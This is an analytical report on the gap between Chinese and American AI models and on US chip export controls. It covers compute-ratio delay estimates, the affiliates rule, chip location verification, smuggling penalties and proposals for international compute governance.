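Rankings change quickly with each release. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world on its index in July but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on that index in August, three points behind Claude Opus 5. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

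Part of that jump from 3 points to 18 came from Artificial Analysis switching its index to harder tests, with questions that developers had not seen. Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, from an investor newsletter, gives scores of 58 for the leading Claude model and 46 for a newer Kimi model soon after the switch. The rest of the jump probably reflects stronger American releases, so the Chinese models may not have got worse. Tom's Hardware says the gap could reach nine months.

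Gaps published as percentages look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7 percent in April, and its *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives 6 percent in June, a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent in October. Models near the top of a scale can have similar scores but very different abilities. For example, V4 and GPT-5.5 were within about three points of each other in mathematics, although GPT-5.5 was far ahead overall.

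All these comparisons use public release dates, but American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead.

### How a resource gap becomes a delay

A developer with less money or fewer chips can often build the same model later, once better methods have made it cheaper. Suppose the leader can spend R times as much as the follower, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost has fallen by a factor of g^t, and the follower can afford the model when g^t equals R. The delay in years is therefore

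t = ln(R) / ln(g)

Large differences in resources produce fairly modest delays. If R is 10, the delay is 1.7 years when g is 4 and 0.9 years when g is 13. Doubling R adds six months when g is 4 and only about three months when g is 13.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Training costs may fall more slowly. For example, a developer can make answers cheaper by training a smaller model for longer, but this makes training more expensive.

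The best recent evidence on training is indirect. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad, and that this gap alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead. With those numbers, the formula again gives an annual factor of about 13.

This 13 includes a follower's gains from both better methods and getting more chips each year. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales of AI computing power have, better methods account for a factor of about 5, and training a given model would get roughly five times cheaper each year. If compute at the frontier has grown faster than that, the factor for methods is smaller.

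The table gives the delay in months. The first two columns apply to a follower whose compute does not grow, and the last column applies to a follower whose compute grows as fast as the leader's.

| Leader's advantage (R) | g = 4 | g = 5 | Combined factor of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| 16 | 24 | 21 | 13 |

The right value of R depends on who is being compared. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cites Epoch AI's finding that the United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent. That makes R at least 7 for the two countries. Epoch AI used customs records and production data, so its figures probably leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap is also growing. The American share was between 60 and 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, and reached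 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

National shares of compute can mislead, though, because a single company develops each model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. Those figures put R between 5 and 10, which gives a delay of 8 to 11 months by the last column's method. The group also points out that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in one project.

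Most measured gaps are well below 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation shortens Chinese developers' lag by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk argues that being a few months behind also lets a developer use techniques that others have already tested, and buy practice tasks and specialised training data after the price has dropped.

### One strong model or many experiments

Chip controls are better at limiting a whole industry than at stopping one training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues. For example, according to Epoch AI, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Even so, when the model came out in November 2025, its score on Epoch AI's index was between those of two leading American models from March and April. A cluster of 758 H100s, the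 smallest that the November 2026 rule on renting covers, could do the computation for that training run in a little over five months.

But a finished model also depends on the experiments behind it, most of which never lead to a release. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that compute shortages leave researchers in China less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to attract Chinese researchers back from the United States. Pay is another obstacle, since Chinese developers offer about an eighth of American salaries.

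Developers are also changing how they use compute. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, would fall from 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026. Post-training, the stage that follows, would rise from about 5 percent to 55 percent. Much of post-training is trial and error, so a developer with few chips may fall behind even if it has enough for the one large pre-training run.

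Developers also need the same chips to serve customers. Mozilla's setup for serving Kimi K3 uses 64 or more. A Chinese developer can therefore score almost as well as its American rivals on a benchmark and still lack the chips to sell its model to everyone who wants it.

### The shortages that developers report

Z.ai, Tencent and Moonshot all ran short of compute in 2026, and Z.ai could not meet demand even after raising prices by 83 percent. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in late November that Z.ai had also delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

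These reports do not prove that the controls caused the shortages. Demand for AI grew very quickly in 2026, and memory chips were scarce everywhere, so Z.ai might have raised its prices even without the controls. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' lack of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Limited capital is a weaker explanation for Z.ai and DeepSeek, which both raised more money in 2026 than they could quickly spend on chips.

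The strongest evidence that the controls matter comes from data centres in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the region had spare computing capacity after the US restricted rentals to Chinese companies. If chips sit idle in Malaysia while Z.ai delays its models for lack of chips, neither a worldwide shortage nor a lack of money can fully explain the delays.

Chinese buyers also still plan to use American chips. According to Banyan Hill, Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese government documents, construction contracts and investment plans, and found over $3.2 billion worth of computing projects that called for restricted Nvidia chips. Some of these projects are only proposals, and the total covers whole facilities, not just the chips. But buyers who thought Huawei's chips were just as good would have less reason to specify Nvidia chips they cannot legally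 import.

### What would China have built without the controls?

Measuring what the controls achieved would require comparing China's progress with what it would have been without them. A before-and-after comparison is not possible because Epoch AI's record of the gap starts in 2023, after the first broad chip controls of October 2022.

The controls were also loose for much of the time since. RAND notes that chips well suited to running models kept reaching China until 2025, while US officials took months to act on warnings. China's record over this period is therefore weak evidence of how it would do under strict controls.

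Some of China's delay would probably exist without any controls, because access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, although developers in countries without chip controls could also buy American chips. The French developer Mistral had this access, yet its Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, when an update of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142. However, Mistral is much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, which might have made far better use of the same access.

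Export licence applications give a rough idea of what Chinese companies would have bought. Between December 2025 and May 2026, American companies applied to sell them 3.4 million H200-class chips. China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so these sales would have multiplied its supply by about 2.8. That increase is equivalent to five months of progress with the combined factor of 13, or nine months with a g of 4 and no growth in compute.

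The estimate could be too high, because companies may request more chips than they expect to get and Beijing might have blocked many of the purchases. Chinese companies would probably also have bought fewer Huawei chips if they could have bought more from Nvidia. The estimate could be too low because it counts only six months of requests, and four years of unrestricted purchases might have added far more. Nvidia's supply was limited, so each chip sold to China might have left one fewer for American developers.

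The gap between Chinese and American models is also hard to interpret because some of China's progress comes from American sources. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks and espionage. Stricter chip controls would reduce some of these outside sources but not others. The same measured gap can therefore occur whether Chinese developers would soon catch up on their own or would fall far behind without American help.

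### Do efficiency gains outrun the controls?

One view is that the controls fail because Chinese developers learn to use limited resources more efficiently. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts see efficiency as part of the explanation for the narrowing gap, alongside the distillation that US agencies allege. The small gap that Stanford reports is striking given that US private investment in AI was 23 times China's, although that comparison leaves out state funds.

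For this view to be true, Chinese developers must be more efficient than their American rivals. Methods that both countries use make models cheaper for both, so they do not help Chinese developers catch up. With the combined factor of 13 in the formula, an American advantage of 16 produces a gap of 13 months. To reduce that gap to seven months, Chinese developers would need to get about 3.6 times as much out of each chip as their rivals do.

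Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers use compute well. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba trained a Qwen3 reasoning model in July 2025 with almost exactly as many operations as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released two weeks later. Alibaba's model scored 145 and OpenAI's 140, but the margins of error overlap. A single pair of models cannot establish a general advantage, and if Alibaba trained on American models' answers, part of its apparent efficiency came from compute that American developers had already used.

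ChinaTalk doubts that the efficiency advantage exists. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find better methods faster than those with many, since finding them takes experiments that need chips. Chinese developers also publish many of their best ideas, so American companies can copy them. Anyone who accepts the efficiency explanation must also account for why the gap has not closed since 2023, and why Chinese buyers will pay about three times last year's price for an H200 server.

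Others think the controls work, but slowly. RAND argues that they have substantially slowed China's progress without blocking it completely. Anthropic goes further and predicts that tighter limits on compute and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but the formula supports the general direction of its argument, since a growing compute gap should eventually lengthen the delay.

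Supporters of this view have to explain why Chinese models seemed to catch up through the summer of 2026 while the American share of new compute was rising. They can point to distillation, smuggled and rented chips, and the time it takes to turn new chips into new models. These explanations are plausible, but they fit almost any short-term narrowing of the gap, which makes the view hard to disprove. It would be strong evidence against this view if the gap stayed at four to eight months through 2027 even though the United States kept most of its compute advantage and closed off rentals and distillation.

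A wider gap in 2027 would be harder to interpret. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, a month before the rule on renting took effect, so either could be the cause. ByteDance may help separate the two, because it is probably the largest Chinese tenant of foreign data centres but was not among the six developers that US agencies accused of distillation in September. If its models fall behind as much as those of the accused companies, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause.

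## What would a containment regime have to cover?

To delay a developer backed by a large state, a regime has to cut off nearly all of the developer's foreign sources of computing power, including the machines and memory used to make chips domestically. It mostly doesn't need to restrict the developer's income. An independent company in a country that imports chips is easier to delay, because cutting off the company's income also works. A small covert group needs so few chips that trade controls are unlikely to stop it.

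### What each aim requires

Export controls can raise a developer's costs even if they cover little. US controls have always had large gaps, yet they have probably helped push up chip prices in China.

Delaying a developer requires controls that cover much more, because the developer can substitute smuggled, rented and domestically made chips for one another. Some leakage is tolerable as long as the developer's total chip supply grows more slowly than its rivals'.

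Foreign governments cannot completely stop Chinese developers from training capable models, because Huawei already makes far more chips than a training run like GLM-5's needs. They can limit how many more chips China makes by withholding chipmaking machines and memory, but only Beijing can take the existing chips out of use.

### Which channels matter for which target

The table rates each channel for three targets. The first is a state-backed developer that resembles DeepSeek. The second is a hypothetical independent company that works near the frontier in a trading country with no AI chip industry. The third is a covert group with about $130 million, enough for some 1,160 H200s.

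| Channel | Developer backed by a large state | Independent company in a trading economy | Small covert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI chips, bought or smuggled | Must close: home-made chips are too few to replace them | Must close: it has no chips from home | Worth closing: but it needs few enough to hide |
| Chipmaking machines, parts and servicing | Must close: they will limit home production in the 2030s | Hardly matters: it has no factory to supply | Hardly matters: it buys finished chips |
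| Foreign memory and foundries | Must close: Huawei built most of its recent chips with them | Worth closing: it might order a chip of its own design | Hardly matters: it buys finished chips |
| Rented compute | Must close: it provides about a fifth of China's total | Must close: it can replace purchases at once | Worth closing: but a small tenant attracts little notice |
| Paid access to foreign models | Worth closing: distillation shortens the lag | Worth closing: for the same reason | Worth closing: a hosted model might do its task |
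| Open-weight models | Hardly matters: Chinese developers make the best ones | Worth closing: they save the cost of a base model | Must close: they replace most of the training |
| Foreign investors and lenders | Hardly matters: investors at home have enough | Must close: few investors at home can pay for frontier work | Hardly matters: it cannot raise money openly |
| Foreign sales | Hardly matters: other money replaces them | Worth closing: its home market is small | Hardly matters: it sells little or nothing |
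| State funds and rich backers | Hardly matters: chips run out before money does | Worth closing: its government might rescue it | Must close: they are its likeliest source of large sums |
| Crime | Hardly matters: the sums are too small | Hardly matters: it would lose its lawful business | Worth closing: theft could pay for the chips |

To contain the state-backed developer, a regime would only have to close the channels that supply computing power. If the chip controls collapsed, it would also have to close channels that supply money, because the developer could then buy chips with whatever money it raised.

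The independent company is the easiest of the three to contain. Blocking sanctions would cut it off from American chips, cloud services and investors at once. Sberbank is richer than such a company would be and has state backing, but it still has not found a seller for the chips it wants. Much would depend on whether the company's government would risk trade with the United States to protect it.

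The covert group's 1,160 chips are less than 0.2 percent of the number smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate. A regime could stop 99 percent of smuggling and still miss these 1,160. Police work and caution about which models developers release would probably do more to stop such a group than stricter export licences.

### The affiliates rule

Until 2025, a separately incorporated subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could usually buy what its parent could not. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended this on 29 September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which covers any company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025).

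National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how exporters must count ownership. They add the listed owners' stakes together, so the rule covers a company with two listed owners holding 30 and 20 percent. They also follow chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a factory, the rule covers the factory, even though the listed company's indirect stake is only a quarter. But the test doesn't measure control, so a listed company could keep 49 percent of a firm and still appoint its board without the rule covering the firm.

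If exporters know that a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much, they must find out or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

The rule was in force for only six weeks. On 30 October 2025, at a summit in Busan, South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend it, and China agreed to suspend export restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The bureau suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and the same notice scheduled it to return the following day unless the bureau acted.

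In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would extend their truce to 10 January 2027. On 5 November, four days before the deadline, the bureau extended the suspension to the same date. It gave no substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule is still set to return automatically in January.

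The bureau estimated that the year's suspension would spare companies just 245 licence applications. That probably understates the rule's effect, because many exporters would drop a doubtful customer without applying. Still, the rule adds little for advanced AI chips, where the headquarters test already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere. It matters more for chipmaking machines, because many of the controls on them apply only to particular Chinese companies.

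An ownership test leaves out factories that no company on the Entity List owns. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7-nanometre production line at a Shanghai factory that was not on the list. By the time governments agree to restrict such a factory, it may already have its machines. The committee therefore wants controls on the most important machines to cover all of China, as the controls on extreme-ultraviolet machines have since 2019. It also supports the STOP Shells Act, which would write the ownership rule into law and make it harder to trade away in the next truce.

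### Which countries must take part

Few countries supply the essential parts of an AI chip, which makes a coalition feasible. Belfield (2024) compares this with nuclear technology in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

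Four suppliers besides the United States are indispensable:

- Taiwan, because TSMC prints Nvidia's processors and does most of the world's advanced packaging.
- The Netherlands, because of ASML's lithography machines.
- Japan, because Tokyo Electron sells close substitutes for restricted American tools.
- South Korea, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most high-bandwidth memory.

If any of them stayed out, China could replace much of what the others withheld at that step. South Korea may matter most in the next few years. The committee cites an estimate that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much high-bandwidth memory as China in 2025, and a projection that the ratio would fall to 70 in 2026.

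Even after a government joins the regime, its companies can supply the target by mistake, as TSMC did with the dies that ended up with Huawei. Companies could also lose a lot of sales if their governments join. China spent $38 billion on products and services from five leading toolmakers in 2024, and its share of ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

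The MATCH Act, which would extend American controls to foreign toolmakers if talks with allies failed, is meant to overcome this reluctance. Earlier drafts would have banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but Eastland reports that the version cleared for the annual defence act would let them do so with American permission. If permission were granted freely, many of the machines could keep running. The White House had given technical comments on the bill but had not endorsed it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

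Countries that host data centres are easier to replace than countries that make chips. A Chinese tenant that loses a site in Malaysia can look for one anywhere with enough electricity and a good network connection. New operators also grow quickly. The committee describes a plan for ByteDance to use 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. The project would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani's existing hardware was worth about $100 million.

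A list of trusted hosts would therefore soon be out of date. It is safer to attach duties to the chips wherever they go, as the November 2026 rule on renting does. But the US government still needs the hosts' help with enforcement, because American agents cannot search a warehouse in Singapore. Singapore's police raided 22 locations in February 2025 and arrested nine people over diverted servers.

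### Finding chips after export

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. Six of them concern a chip's location.

| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs | Sales to banned customers and shipments that don't match the licence | Forged papers and long chains of resellers | Low |
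| Visiting the site and checking serial numbers | Missing chips | High cost and fake equipment | High |
| Watching the site through fixed cameras | Missing or moved chips | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium |
| Directing staff around the site with a camera | Missing chips where there are no fixed cameras | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium |
| Asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours | Chips that have left the country | Needs a register of owners, and serial numbers can be swapped | High |
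| Timing a chip's replies to a server at a known place | Chips running in the wrong place | Does not work in transit or storage | High |

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit a site. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working replica servers, labelled them with serial numbers from machines already sent to China, and had one defendant pose as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works.

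Timing replies is harder to fake. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only the chip's secret key can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A server in Singapore can get a response from a chip in Johor within a few milliseconds, while a response from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

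Delaying a reply only makes a chip look farther away, which may hide its location but cannot make it appear to be in Johor. An unusually fast private line might make the chip look closer if the software expects ordinary network delays, and an attacker who controlled the trusted server could falsify the times. More servers near high-risk countries would make both tricks harder. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest annual figure is about the price of 110 H200s in mainland China.

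Random requests need surprisingly few chips. If a share f of the registered chips has disappeared, the chance that n requests find at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 22 requests give a 90 percent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If 1 percent are missing, it takes 230 requests to reach the same chance. The size of the register hardly affects these numbers, provided it lists many more chips than are requested. The deadline may be too long, though, since a smuggler in southern China could fly a chip back to Singapore in less than a day.

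A location check does not reveal who is using a chip. The other four methods address this by investigating who owns the buyer, auditing the exporter's own checks, comparing the declared use with the buyer's business, and auditing how much compute a cloud company gives each customer. The compute audit is the most relevant to rented chips, because it could expose a large customer even if the chips it rents never leave Malaysia.

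### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 and has since been added to the defence package, which Congress had not yet passed in early December. It would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism that verifies their location. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

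Eastland describes the current version as requiring either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory. The wording leaves the department free to demand timed replies from every chip or to accept much weaker evidence.

Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but it now plans to track some of its chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software locates GPUs using data from the servers and the delay in their replies, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with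 new strict guidelines attached* (TechRadar) notes that it has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. If each counts as one H100, that is less than a tenth of what Chinese companies were renting abroad in November. Neither the software nor the act would do much about chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install an update that reports them.

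### Staff and penalties

Avellar and Grunewald say the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology for the job. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that sum will be enough, so they favour checks that exporters or private auditors can carry out. The bureau would first have to set up a system to accredit auditors.

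More inspectors would not solve the problem inside China. The committee quotes a letter in which House members say that American officials need Chinese permission for each visit, may wait months for it, and are escorted by Chinese security personnel while they work.

The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. At recent prices, the civil fine may not deter smuggling. Suppose a smuggler places a large order for H200s, pays $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, and sells them in China for $112,000, gaining $72,000 per chip. A fine of twice the purchase price would be $80,000 per chip, which would outweigh the gain only if the smuggler expected at least a 90% chance of being caught. If the bureau based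 the fine on the selling price, a chance of about one in three would be enough. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom American prosecutors can arrest.

Large suppliers such as Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does with their products only if they had "knowledge" of the diversion. The committee believes many exporters treat the possible fines as a tolerable cost. It recommends higher penalties and wants chief executives to personally certify high-risk licence applications.

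Rewards for informants might help an agency with few investigators. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bureau would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed a vote in the House.

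### Limits that bind every state

Export controls restrict a country's rivals and leave its own developers free. Several researchers have proposed regimes that would limit everyone.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check how each state regulates its largest training runs. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, only states that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips. The agreement would use the same chokepoints as today's controls, but a state could regain access to chips by accepting inspections. Under today's controls, a Chinese developer cannot regain access however openly it works.

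*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a regime that would prevent any training run above a set amount of computation. Chips would stop working after a fixed number of operations, a global register would track them, and governments would limit the number of chips factories could make. An expert panel would revise the threshold as training methods improved.

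A regime that included China could cover Chinese-made chips, which no foreign embargo can do. In return, the United States would have to accept limits on its own developers and let rivals verify them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites the START treaties as a precedent, since Washington and Moscow allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But he does not expect today's leaders to accept such terms unless they come to see them as necessary to avoid catastrophe.

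The technology is not ready either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations and cryptographic proof of what it has trained. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment, so these tools might not be widespread before the middle of 2032.

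Until then, inspectors would have to rely on site visits, electricity use and satellite images. Avellar and Grunewald warn against inspecting only declared sites, because that approach helped Iraq hide a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA in the 1980s. Ansari thinks hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's methods do, not prevent it.

### Why waiting makes restraint harder

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI, should they later want to. As chips spread to more owners and countries, regulators would have more places to check. Better training methods also let developers train a given model on smaller clusters.

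xAI's Grok 4 took about 217 times as many operations to train as a cluster at the threshold of the November 2026 rule can perform in 90 days. If better methods divide the computation needed by g each year, then after ln(217) / ln(g) years that cluster could train an equally capable model in 90 days. Barnett cites estimates of g between 3 and 60, which give 4.9 and 1.3 years respectively.

Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. A government could consolidate scattered data centres at great cost, but it could not make researchers forget a better method or prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before such a model exists, by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few countries and developing ways to monitor how chips are used.

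The argument is strongest for a fixed danger threshold, but nobody knows where that threshold is. If a dangerous model needed 1,000 times as much computation as Grok 4, the slow estimate would grow by 6.3 years and the fast one by 1.7 years. Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return and sees this as a reason to act early. Someone who doubts that restraint will ever be necessary could just as reasonably object to making sacrifices for it now.

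Export controls will also make a later agreement harder to verify if they drive Chinese developers from rented chips to smuggled ones. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find later because they leave few formal records. Barnett supports stricter enforcement, but he would also steer small buyers towards the cloud, which keeps chips in large data centres that governments can monitor.

### What near-complete coverage would cost

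The United States has already retreated from wider coverage under pressure from China, giving up the affiliates rule, at least for a time, to get rare earths. China also agreed to issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite exports to American users and their suppliers, according to National Law Review. The licences in effect lifted some controls dating from 2023, before the affiliates rule existed.

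Supporters of containment reply that the United States can build stockpiles and find other suppliers. They can also point out that the truce did not prevent the November 2026 rule on renting. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and until they open, Beijing can threaten to cut supplies each time Washington closes another channel.

Lost sales are easier to measure. ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, about a fifth of it (roughly €9 billion) from China, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie* (2026). The MATCH Act threatens part of that Chinese revenue. ASML also expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it can make, so it could probably sell many of the affected machines elsewhere. If the AI boom ended, however, the same controls would cost toolmakers much more and leave them less to spend on research.

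Allies resent having the decision made for them. The Dutch government has protested the MATCH Act, and a member of parliament from the liberal VVD party called it disastrous for ASML. The bill's supporters can answer that the present arrangement is unfair too, because American toolmakers lose business to foreign competitors that face looser rules. Common rules would end that advantage, but allies are more likely to enforce rules they have agreed to than ones Washington imposes.

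Some buyers may turn to Chinese suppliers. Mondaq's *“America First” For AI Chips* reports that opponents of an earlier bill to give American customers priority for AI chips argued that excessive controls could drive partners to rivals. They wanted to export more American technology instead. This risk is distant for AI chips, since Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, but more immediate for memory. The House committee reports that Qualcomm, Dell and HP have begun qualifying China's CXMT as a supplier during the worldwide shortage. Their orders could help pay for the factories that China needs to make high-bandwidth memory.

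The worst consequence of containment would be war. A state that expects to lose a technological race because of an embargo may go to war before it falls further behind. The usual example is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which came a few months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. While China can still buy chips made in Taiwan, it has a reason not to go to war over the island, because it would lose that supply. Denying China all of those chips would remove that reason.

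The reply is that China has many other reasons to avoid such a war, and that present controls are far from total. Chinese companies can still buy less powerful Nvidia chips and most ordinary foreign electronics. This reply is convincing if the controls cover only advanced AI chips, but less so if they also cut off ordinary chips, finance and trade. Barnett adds that a war would make an agreement on AI almost impossible and might push both sides to develop AI faster. Licensing some sales and rentals would give Beijing more to lose from a war, but every licence would also give Chinese developers more computing power.
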